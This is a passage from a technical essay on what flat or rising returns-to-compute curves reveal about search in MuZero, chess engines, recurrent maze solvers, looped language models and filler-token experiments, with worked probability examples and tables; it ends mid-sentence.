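The same search program can have a steep curve on one task and a flat one on another. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. Both systems use Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads, but MuZero has to learn this. It turns the current position into a hidden state s, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning, and a trained network g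 predicts what follows from an action a:

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward and s′ is the next hidden state. A second network takes s′ and predicts which actions are promising and how well the game will go. The search program chains these predictions to explore possible futures.

In Go, MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained system up to ten seconds per move. It kept getting stronger with more time and matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect model of the game.

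In a similar test on 57 Atari video games, MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per search. Its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. A tester who started at 100 simulations would have found no gain from adding more, even though MuZero was certainly searching.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. They also note that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's first choice. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. That would resemble the Sokoban agent, whose gain from thinking steps on medium levels shrank late in training. Some games also had no room for improvement. With 50 simulations, MuZero reached the maximum scores of 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing. The average curve can't show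 how much each cause contributed.

### How much planning adds at test time

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examines MuZero's uses of search separately. During training, search helps choose the agent's actions and provides better targets for its network to imitate. During testing, it helps choose actions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with some of these uses removed and compared them on eight tasks, using a scale on which an untrained network scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

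MuZero's median score was 46.7 when it looked only one step ahead during training and did no search in the test, and 90.3 when it used full search throughout training but still none in the test. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from using it in training, which in Millidge's terms means that MuZero had amortised much of its search.

In a second experiment, they varied the number of simulations that fully trained MuZero agents ran at test time, up to 625. They did this once with the learned model and once with the real game simulator in its place. The table gives rank correlations between the number of simulations and the score, where 1 means the score always rises with more simulations and −1 means it always falls.

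| Task | Score without search in the test | Correlation, learned model | Correlation, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 32.6 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 55.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 87.7 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Cheetah (running) | 94.8 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
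| Minipacman | 96.8 | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hero | 100.3 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

With the learned model, Hamrick and colleagues found a statistically reliable trend in only three tasks. More simulations helped in Acrobot and Sokoban and hurt in Minipacman. Across tasks, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations than with each agent's usual number, between 10 and 50. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model's predictions may add up over long imagined sequences.

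Ms. Pacman shows most clearly that a flat curve can come from poor predictions. Extra search had no detectable effect with the learned model, but the same search program more than doubled its score at 625 simulations when it used the real simulator. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulator also included information that the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In most tasks the improvement was small even with the simulator, and the median gain was about two percentage points over the usual score.

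Hamrick and colleagues also replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and then takes the action with the highest predicted value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the real simulator. In Sokoban, five search steps try each of the five available actions once, but choosing the highest-valued one gave much worse results than playing the action the network rated most probable. The network had learned values for the situations it usually encountered, so its values for unusual actions were probably less accurate. Monte Carlo tree search hides this weakness by concentrating on actions to which the network already assigns high probability.

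### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Long before MuZero, researchers had found that deeper search can make a program's decisions worse even when the program knows the rules perfectly. Nau (1983) reports a large class of games in which searching deeper consistently does so for a wide range of scoring functions, despite what he describes as an almost universal belief that it improves a program's choices. Judea Pearl and others also investigated this effect, known as game-tree pathology.

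The cause is the way minimax combines scores. Suppose that every position is either a win or a loss for the program and has two continuations. The program can't search to the end of the game, so a scoring function labels the positions where the search stops. It mislabels each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. One level up, on the program's turn, there are three possibilities:

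- If both continuations lose, minimax wrongly reports a win when either label is wrong. The probability is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.
- If exactly one continuation wins, minimax wrongly reports a loss when the winning one has the wrong label and the losing one the right label. The probability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.
- If both continuations win, minimax wrongly reports a loss only when both labels are wrong. The probability is 0.05² = 0.25%.

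The same figures apply on the opponent's turn, with wins and losses swapped. A level of search can therefore nearly double the error rate, leave it almost unchanged or nearly eliminate it, depending on the game.

At one extreme is a *knife-edge* game, in which a player about to move in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. At the other is a *stable* game, in which once a player is winning, every continuation also wins. In each game, the program must choose between one winning move and one losing move, and it picks at random if it gives both the same label. If it mistakes the losing move for a win with probability a, and the winning move for a loss with probability b, it chooses correctly with probability 1 − (a + b)/2.

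| Moves searched ahead | Correct choices, knife-edge game | Correct choices, stable game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 99.98% |
| 7 | 74.5% | over 99.99% |

Extra search in the stable game combines many readings of the same fact, so isolated errors cancel out. In the knife-edge game, one wrong label can change the result at every level up to the root, and a deeper tree has more labels that could be wrong.

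Suppose that half the positions in a test come from each game. The program then chooses correctly 95.0% of the time whether it searches one move ahead or three, since the average of 90.7 and 99.3 is 95.0. The curve between these depths is flat even though deeper search helps in one half of the test and hurts in the other.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises later work by Nau and others, who found that lookahead pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions tend to have unrelated values, and the scoring function can give only a few different scores. They found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah, but did not find it to be widespread in real games.

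The scoring function alone can determine whether deeper search makes play worse. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same game-playing program with two scoring functions. One recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, while the other could recognise them at several levels. Deeper search made play worse with the first function but not with the second.

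Some of the early mathematical results may also have depended on unrealistic assumptions about error. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a minimax model with real-valued scores shows no pathology if it represents the scoring error appropriately. But the problem also occurs outside two-player games and theory. *Thinking Too Much* studies cases where looking further ahead leads to worse pathfinding decisions on maps from commercial computer games.

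### Many samples and an imperfect checker

Repeated sampling with a checker is another external search, and its results depend on the checker. Villalobos and Atkinson illustrate this with AlphaCode, a system that writes solutions to competitive programming problems. One measure counts a problem as solved if *any* of the system's k samples is correct, so extra samples can't hurt. A second measure allows the system to submit only ten samples, chosen without knowing for certain which are correct, and by this measure adding samples eventually stops helping.

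In the earlier example, a network that gave the right answer 13% of the time had about a 75% chance of success with ten draws and a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and that the program submits the first answer the checker accepts. Out of 10,000 draws, the checker would on average accept 1,235 right answers (0.13 × 0.95 × 10,000) and 435 wrong ones (0.87 × 0.05 × 10,000). An accepted answer is therefore right about 74% of the time (1,235 / 1,670).

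| Maximum number of draws | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 75% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 74% |

Between 50 and 500 draws, the curve with the imperfect checker is flat. More draws cannot raise this ceiling, but it would rise with a network that produces more right answers or a checker that rejects more wrong ones.

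Extra draws can even lower accuracy if the program keeps the answer the checker scores highest. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the checker scores above every right one, but the checker otherwise ranks right answers first. The program succeeds about 92% of the time with either 20 or 80 draws, because the better chance of drawing a right answer is offset by the greater risk of drawing the overrated one. With 1,000 draws, it succeeds only about 37% of the time.

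Other measurements suggest that more samples can stop helping even when checking is reliable. Villalobos and Atkinson report that Minerva, a language model for mathematics, stopped improving after a certain number of samples, even when one correct sample was enough to count a problem as solved.

### A solution found and then overruled

Program F in the earlier puzzle example searched for an answer and then discarded it. Sandmann and colleagues investigated whether something similar happens in Leela's move-proposing network. They showed that a trained network can compute a good answer and then output a different one, although the look-ahead in Leela's network may not be search in the strict sense.

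The researchers read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer, as in their layer-by-layer tournament. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first after an earlier layer, but the full network plays a different one. The solution to some of these puzzles is an immediate checkmate.

They repeated the Jenner team's analyses on 8,648 failures, all of them forgotten puzzles. They chose only puzzles in which the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves were on the board. The network could therefore finish each combination, even though it did not start it.

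Look-ahead seemed to be working. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing the key weight in L12H12, the attention head discussed earlier, had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The network still ranked the right move first in 63.4% of the puzzles immediately before the last part of its final layer.

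The forgotten moves were mostly bold. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, it predicted a better result for the game after the right move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They measured this using scores from an older version of Stockfish for features such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For a feature c, the preference of layer ℓ is

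Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

where Δc_m is the change in the feature that move m produces, π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives the move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while later layers gave increasing weight to safety.

When the activations at layer 13 were pushed in the direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, the share of 10,000 general puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose this setting.

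This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it does not show that every recovered solution came from look-ahead. Most of these puzzles reward a sacrifice, so making the network bolder could help it solve some of them without look-ahead. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and restoring a lost solution cannot explain those successes. But when the researchers pushed the activations much earlier, at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain still appeared in the final layer. That suggests the push worked mainly by weakening the late override.

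The study has other limits. The team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested causes in only one. The Stockfish features are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and nobody has yet identified the exact computation that overrides the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full Leela engine, with its external tree search, on the forgotten puzzles. It solved none of them when it examined a single position, because it played the network's first choice. It solved 53.7% with 8 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. The tree search corrects the network's choice by examining what happens after each move.

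If a network of this kind could spend more time on its internal look-ahead, its answers might not improve. In 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move already ranked first in the second-to-last layer. More look-ahead might strengthen that preference enough to keep the move first in the final layer, or the final layer might demote it again. If the move were demoted again, the returns curve would stay flat even though the network had found the solution.

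### What harder problems can reveal

When search has been exhausted on a problem, the natural next step is to test the program on a harder one. The tic-tac-toe program's minimax procedure would also work in chess if the program stopped at a fixed depth and scored the positions it reached. With a reasonable scoring function, its play would improve with more time. A list of tic-tac-toe replies would be useless in chess, so chess would distinguish two programs that gave identical curves on tic-tac-toe.

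Harder problems are less useful when the scoring is poor, because they may make the scoring worse. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with their learned model, extra search gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator gave somewhat larger gains, but performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new kind of maze, and it fell at 3,125 simulations. The agents had plenty of room to improve and were certainly searching, but their learned values and move preferences were too unreliable on unfamiliar mazes for more search to help much.

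An experimenter can expose faulty scoring by replacing the scores or predictions with better ones and leaving the search unchanged, as in the Ms. Pacman experiment with the simulator. This is straightforward in MuZero, because its model is a separate component, but much harder for a possible search inside a network.

Harder problems may not expose an overruled search either, and some may make overruling more common. Among the general chess puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. If a tester chose more puzzles with surprising sacrifices, Leela's last layers would reject more good moves. The tester would see more wrong answers, and would have to read the intermediate layers to discover that the network had found some of the right moves.

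## Networks never trained to use extra steps

A recurrent network's loop will always accept another step, but training determines whether the step helps. Let p be the layers that take in a problem x, r the block of layers inside the loop, and h the output stage that turns the network's state into an answer. After m steps, the network's answer is

h(r(r(… r(p(x)) …))), with r applied m times

Training that always uses ten steps adjusts the weights until h gives the correct output from the tenth state, but it never tests h on the eleventh. In this respect, the network resembles a contract algorithm that accepts only one budget.

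A hypothetical network marks the squares on the path through a maze. Each step adds 0.10 to the activation at every square on the path and 0.04 at every other square, and the output stage marks all squares above 0.5. After ten steps, the path squares are at 1.0 and the others at 0.4, so the network marks exactly the right path. After thirteen steps, the others have reached 0.52, and the network marks the whole maze. The gap between the two groups has grown from 0.6 to 0.78, but the output stage's threshold no longer falls between them.

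### From small problems to larger ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems and then gave them harder problems and more steps. Each step, which they call an iteration, runs the same block of four layers. They used three tasks:

- *Prefix sums.* The network reads a string of zeros and ones. At each position, it must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 10010 becomes 11100.
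- *Mazes.* The network sees a picture of a maze and must mark the shortest path from start to finish.
- *Chess puzzles.* The network must find the best move, after training on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a collection from Lichess.

Networks trained on 32-bit strings with 9 to 11 iterations solved only 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings when they ran for the same number of iterations. With more iterations, they solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Ordinary feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings. On mazes, networks trained with 20 iterations on 9-by-9 grids solved about half of the 13-by-13 ones, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. Extra iterations brought modest gains in chess.

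On problems as easy as those in training, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the networks ran more iterations. They already solved more than 99% of new 32-bit strings and more than 97% of new 9-by-9 mazes, and the extra iterations lowered these figures by a few tenths of a percentage point.

The prefix-sum results also show that a rising curve is weak evidence of search. The network settles the early bits first and works its way along the string, much as a person keeping a running count would. This procedure doesn't require it to compare candidate answers.

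Schwarzschild and colleagues used the answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, rather than the last one. This rule can hide later mistakes. In one maze they illustrate, the network had the right path at the seventh and eighth iterations, but by the ninth a few squares had flipped. They ask whether anyone could build a network whose performance only improves with added time, since a person who has solved a maze doesn't suddenly get it wrong.

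### Overthinking and two remedies

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam et al., 2022) calls this problem overthinking. A recurrent network overthinks when running for more iterations than it did in training makes it less accurate. Some of the networks in the study collapsed entirely when they ran for too long. The Sokoban agent's slight decline after 16 thinking steps may be a mild case of overthinking.

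They suspected that the networks were forgetting the problem. The original design shows the network the maze once, at the start. After that, each iteration works only from the state that the previous one left behind, so any small distortion can build up over hundreds of iterations. Their first remedy, called recall, feeds the problem back in at every step. If φ_n is the state after n iterations, the update changes from

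φ_n = r(φ_(n−1)) to φ_n = r(φ_(n−1), x)

The other remedy, which Bansal and colleagues call progressive loss, changes the training. They let the network run for a random number of iterations, treat the resulting state as a fresh start, and then train it to reach the solution after a further random number, with the two numbers adding up to at most 30. The network can't rely on doing one thing at the fifth iteration and another at the sixth, because it has no information about which iteration it is on. It is also trained to improve half-finished or faulty work. They mix progressive loss with the ordinary training objective in proportions that they chose separately for each task.

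They then tested the networks on problems far larger than any in training. The table gives the best average accuracy that each kind of network reached at any number of iterations.

| Network | 512-bit strings (trained on 32) | 59×59 mazes (trained on 9×9) | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, original design | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
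| With recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

On the large mazes, the original network's accuracy stays at zero as iterations increase, while the network with both remedies reaches its best accuracy after about 980 iterations. The two networks have nearly the same layers and learned from the same small mazes. In chess, the best scores are close together, but the designs differ more after about 70 iterations, when every recurrent design except the one with both remedies lost a good deal of accuracy. The chess figures are also less reliable, because about half of the chess networks failed to master their training puzzles and Bansal and colleagues left those out of the averages.

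Further experiments support the idea that the original networks forget the maze. The researchers let networks work on one 13-by-13 maze for 50 iterations, then replaced their states with states from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the first maze in at least 97% of cases. Networks without recall never did, because the swap had overwritten their only description of it. When the researchers instead added random noise to the state after the first iteration, accuracy fell to zero without recall and stayed at 100% with it.

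The original network still solved about 86% of 13-by-13 mazes at its best. Its flat line on larger mazes therefore reflects how long it can retain a problem, and doesn't show what method it uses on the problems it can retain. A tester also couldn't apply either remedy to a finished network to see what it would do with a better memory, because both require training a new network, which may learn a different method.

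### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes path independence as a general property that separates networks that can use extra steps from those that can't. A network is path independent on a given input if it settles into the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from.

They illustrate this with two simple rules. Under the rule "add 1, then halve", starting from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, while starting from 9 gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 1, so a bad start only delays convergence. Under the rule "add 1", the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps, and more steps don't bring it closer to any fixed value.

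Anil and colleagues measure path independence by running a network on two problems, A and B, until it settles on each. They then restart it on A from the state it had reached on B, and on B from the state it had reached on A. The network is path independent if it returns to its earlier states. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On 13-by-13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, while one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers used the most damaging starting states they could find, the lower-scoring network's accuracy fell to zero, while the other's stayed at 100%.

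Across many networks, high path-independence scores went with high accuracy when the networks ran for far longer than in training. To test whether path independence caused the accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of their prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of steps the network ran during training, raised both path independence and accuracy on longer strings. A penalty on path independence lowered both. Progressive loss probably works for a similar reason, because it also trains a network from many different starting states.

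These experiments make a good case that path independence helps a network use more time, but path independence is a different property from search. A program can search for the highest point in a landscape by repeatedly checking the ground on every side and stepping to the highest spot. It generates candidates, scores them and chooses by score, but it ends on the hill nearest its starting point, so its result is path dependent, and further steps don't improve it. The rule "add 1, then halve" is path independent but doesn't search, like the square-root method described earlier. Repeating it leads towards 1 from any starting number, without comparing candidates.

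Anil and colleagues also found that a network can become path independent without running for many iterations on each input during training. Some very shallow networks trained with mixed starting states did poorly at their training depth but perfectly when they ran for many more iterations. A network's training depth is therefore not enough to predict its returns curve.

### Which method did the maze networks learn?

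Bansal and colleagues say their networks learned a scalable algorithm. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues doubted that this had been established, because the earlier studies had made the test mazes harder only by making them larger. They tested the best maze networks from Bansal's and Anil's teams on mazes that also differed in other ways.

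Knutson and colleagues confirmed the earlier results on larger mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, Bansal's network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. But in all the mazes from the earlier studies, the starting square had only one exit. When Knutson and colleagues made the small change of allowing several exits, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes, the size used in training, fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal's network and to 94% for Anil's. Additional iterations didn't recover the lost accuracy.

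They also opened extra gaps in the walls, which created loops and so more than one route to the finish. Accuracy dropped sharply, and running Bansal's network beyond 30 iterations did not change its answers.

Bansal's network left loops in its answers, which suggested that it was using dead-end filling, an old method for solving mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off any square that has only one way out, apart from the start and the finish, and repeats this until no dead ends remain. This leaves only the solution in a maze without loops, but it never removes a loop, because every square on a loop has at least two ways out. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs matched in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong.

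The match is only approximate. These comparisons used mazes that start at a dead end. Dead-end filling would also have solved the mazes with several exits at the start, but the network often failed on those. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network has partly learned dead-end filling. When they retrained the same design on mazes in which every wall had a 1% chance of being open, it handled loops far better but became worse at larger mazes, and they could no longer match it to any known algorithm.

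Dead-end filling isn't search in the strict sense, because it never scores routes against each other. If Bansal's network works in roughly this way, its curve on large mazes without loops, one of the steepest rises measured in a recurrent network, comes from a process that only eliminates squares. Its curve on mazes with loops is flat because the process has no squares left to eliminate. Someone who judged by returns alone would conclude that the network searches in mazes without loops but not in mazes with them, when it probably does much the same thing in both.

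Knutson and colleagues also tracked the network's state during very long runs. In most mazes it ended up alternating between two states, rather than settling at a fixed point as Bansal's team had suggested. The alternation did no harm because the output stage produced the right path from both states.

### Language models that reuse layers

Some newer language models send each token through the same block of layers several times. In these looped models, an experimenter can add steps within a single pass.

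Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind. They report that more loops improved its results on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would normally use.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which ran for at most four loops in training. It reports scores for one to eight loops. The figures below are for the 2.6-billion-parameter version. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a sensible continuation of a passage. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems in mathematics and science. The OlympiadBench scores are for a variant trained further to write out its reasoning.

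| Loops | HellaSwag | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 51.6 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| 4 (most in training) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 73.8 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 79.5 | 72.2 | 39.3 |

All three curves rise steeply up to about the third loop and stop rising after the fourth. Beyond that, the HellaSwag score stays flat, the MMLU score falls by about two points, and the OlympiadBench score falls by nearly half. OlympiadBench may fall so much further because the model has to write a long solution, in which small losses of quality at each token can add up. But on the paper's safety tests, the models kept improving beyond the fourth loop, so the direction of the curve depends on the test.

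Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* that extra loops stay useful only while the loop produces the kind of state that the output stage learned to read, which would explain why improvement stops where training stopped. They tested Ouro on logic circuits, where the answer is always one of two tokens. Its accuracy declined slowly, from 64.2% with four loops to 58.3% with 32. When they removed the operation that rescales the state between loops, accuracy fell to 5.8% at three loops and to zero at four. Guessing between the two tokens would score 50%, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving either permitted answer. The overall size of the state had barely changed.

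The damaged Ouro model apparently no longer held the right answer, at least not in a simple form, since a new linear probe did little better than chance. In much smaller models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained themselves, however, retraining only the output stage recovered a third of the accuracy lost to a similar change, and retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it. The remaining layers must have kept the information needed for the answer, even though a tester who saw only the outputs would have thought those models incapable of the task.

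Other recent results vary a good deal:

- *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model trained with zero to three extra loops. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at two extra loops, with 79.2%, and fell to 78.2% at three, so a loop can stop helping even within the range of training. One explanation the paper offers is that additional loops carry the state away from what the output layers are used to reading.
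- *UpLoop* (2026) reports a small gain. A model trained with three loops improved its average score from 58.07 to 58.55 with a fourth, though not on every test.
- *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a small network for three loops to work out which points in a network of links are connected, using chains of four points. It solved chains of 16 points perfectly with six loops but failed with fewer or more. A tester who tried three, five and eight loops would have recorded three failures and a flat line.
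- *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared separate training runs of the same designs on binary addition. Some looped networks still worked on numbers far longer than those in training, while others collapsed soon after the trained length. The spread in accuracy between runs was 0.087 for one looped design and 0.122 for another, against less than 0.01 for networks of fixed depth.

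The addition result shows that two networks can share an architecture, a task and a training procedure and still differ in whether they can use extra steps. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about a design from one trained network.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Ordinary language models don't loop, but a tester can give them more positions to compute on. The tester asks a question, adds meaningless text such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, and makes the model answer immediately, without written reasoning. The model runs a full pass at each filler token, where it can use the question, and it can then use the results of those passes when it answers. The filler carries no information, so it can help only by providing room to compute or by changing how the model treats the question.

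In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested filler tokens on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found no benefit. Their result inspired *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post that Sachan wrote the same year at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Sachan tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and none of them improved. A commenter found this unsurprising because fixed, meaningless text gives a model no information about the task. The commenter also suggested that where filler does seem to help, its strangeness might lead the model to treat the question as hard.

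In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) warned against concluding from the null results that transformers can't use filler at all. They pointed out that the limit might lie in the transformer design, in how training finds solutions, or only in the size of the models tested so far. They also trained small transformers that learned to use filler, which showed that the design allows it.

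From late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped run some of the initial experiments for Sachan's post, tested newer models. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, he reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on relatively easy competition mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million trials. Many other recent models also improved substantially. The gain hardly changed when the instructions called the filler "distractor tokens" or didn't explain it, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

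Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect to filler, but there is another possible reason for this gain. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the first half of a question before seeing the second half. In a repeated copy, it can use the whole question to interpret each word.

Greenblatt found larger effects with questions that require a model to look up one fact in order to find another, such as the birth year of *Fidelio*'s composer. He reports in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* that filler and repetition greatly improved the most capable models' performance on them. But a reader of Redwood Research's blog who had tried filler with DeepSeek v3, a model released in late 2024, saw no statistically significant gain.

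In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt also estimated that Opus 4.5, answering immediately without writing out any reasoning, can solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical entrant in a demanding American school competition three and a half minutes. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

The same test gave a flat result for Claude 2 in 2023 and a clear gain for Claude Opus 4.5 about two years later. The published results don't show whether size, training data or something else made the difference. A flat result for particular models therefore doesn't show that language models in general can't benefit from extra positions.

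It doesn't follow that Claude 2 was searching all along but lacked the room. It may have had no internal search for the filler to assist. It may also have had a search that couldn't spread its work over meaningless tokens, or one that needed more layers in sequence, which filler doesn't supply. The gain in Opus 4.5 doesn't show search either, since a model could use the extra positions to look up several facts or do parts of a calculation in parallel, without comparing candidate answers.

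## How much a flat result shows and what would show more

A flat returns curve can't prove that a system does no search, but it can make search less likely. How much less likely depends on how often searching systems would produce a flat curve in the same test, compared with systems that don't search. If both kinds would nearly always produce one, the result is almost no evidence either way.

### Weighing a flat curve

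Let S mean that the system searches, N that it doesn't, and F that the curve is flat. By Bayes' rule, the probability of search after a flat result is

P(S | F) = P(F | S) P(S) / [P(F | S) P(S) + P(F | N) P(N)]

If someone starts with even odds, P(S) and P(N) are both 0.5 and cancel, so P(S | F) is P(F | S) divided by the sum of P(F | S) and P(F | N). The table applies this formula to three cases. The two values of 1 follow from the design of fixed-depth networks, but the other inputs are illustrative guesses.

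| Test | Chance of a flat curve with search | Chance of a flat curve without search | Probability of search after a flat curve | Probability of search after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth network | 1 | 1 | 50% | No rise possible |
| Recurrent network not trained to use extra steps | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 67% |
| Well-designed test | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% | 82% |

A flat result from the fixed-depth network does not change the probability that it searches internally. A flat result from the untrained recurrent network barely changes it, because most such networks would fail to use the extra steps whether or not they search. Only the well-designed test lowers the probability substantially, and it still leaves an 11% chance that the network searches.

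The starting odds matter too. Someone who began 80% confident that the system searches would still be 33% confident after a flat result in the well-designed test, while someone who began at 10% would end at about 1%.

To lower the probability that a system searches internally from 50% to below 1%, a tester would need a flat curve to be more than 99 times as likely without search as with it. If systems that don't search produce flat curves 80% of the time, no more than about one in 124 systems that do search could produce one. Nobody knows enough about learned search to defend a figure that low.

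Repeating the test adds less evidence than an independent test would. Two independent flat results would reduce the probability of search to about 1.5%. But if a network's search can't use extra steps, it will fail to use them both times, and the second result adds almost nothing.

### Gains without search

The table gives systems that don't search a 20% chance of a rising curve, because extra compute can help in other ways, such as by averaging out errors. Suppose that each pass through a loop gives a network a noisy reading of whether a chess position is winning, and each reading is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest. The majority of three readings is right 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 75% of the time, so the network improves with more passes even though it never considers alternative plans.

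An agent can also gain from extra compute by gradually refining a single answer, and Taufeeque and colleagues thought in 2024 that the Sokoban agent might be doing this. Bush and colleagues likewise warned that an agent's gains from extra compute might come from a mechanism that only resembles planning in the environments tested, so they examined the agent's activations.

Such gains make both a rise and a flat curve weaker evidence. If half of all systems without search improved with extra compute, a rise in the well-designed test would make search only 64% likely instead of 82%. A flat curve would leave search 17% likely instead of 11%, because systems without search would produce flat curves less often.

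### What a better test needs

The figures in the table's last row hold only if the test meets three conditions. The network should have trained with varying amounts of compute, so that training rewarded it for using extra steps well. The tasks should include problems that the network fails but a stronger solver solves. The smallest compute budget should be low enough that the network does badly. A curve that climbs and then levels off at least shows that the network can use extra compute, whereas one that is flat from the start may mean that the extra steps never fed into any useful computation.

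The test also needs a positive control, a system known to search that goes through the same procedure. If the control's curve is flat as well, the test can't detect search. The control should resemble the network under test. Monte Carlo tree search would be a poor control for a recurrent network, because its designers built it to use whatever time it gets. The looped version of the corridor planner, which runs value iteration, would be a closer match, as would the Sokoban agent if it does search.

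One control isn't enough to justify the figure of 0.1. Suppose a tester tries ten searching networks and all ten improve. At 95% confidence, the true share of such networks with flat curves could still be as high as 26%. It would take 29 controls, all improving, to show that the share is below 10%. Controls that don't search would also be useful, because they would replace the guess of 0.8 with a measurement.

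Even 29 controls would be a biased sample, because they would all be networks whose search somebody had built or found. A search that is hard to find may respond differently to extra compute.

### Enough trials

A real gain can disappear in the noise of a small test. Suppose that extra compute raises a network's success rate from 66% to 71%, which is close to the gain that Taufeeque and colleagues measured in their Sokoban agent. The number of independent levels needed in each condition is approximately

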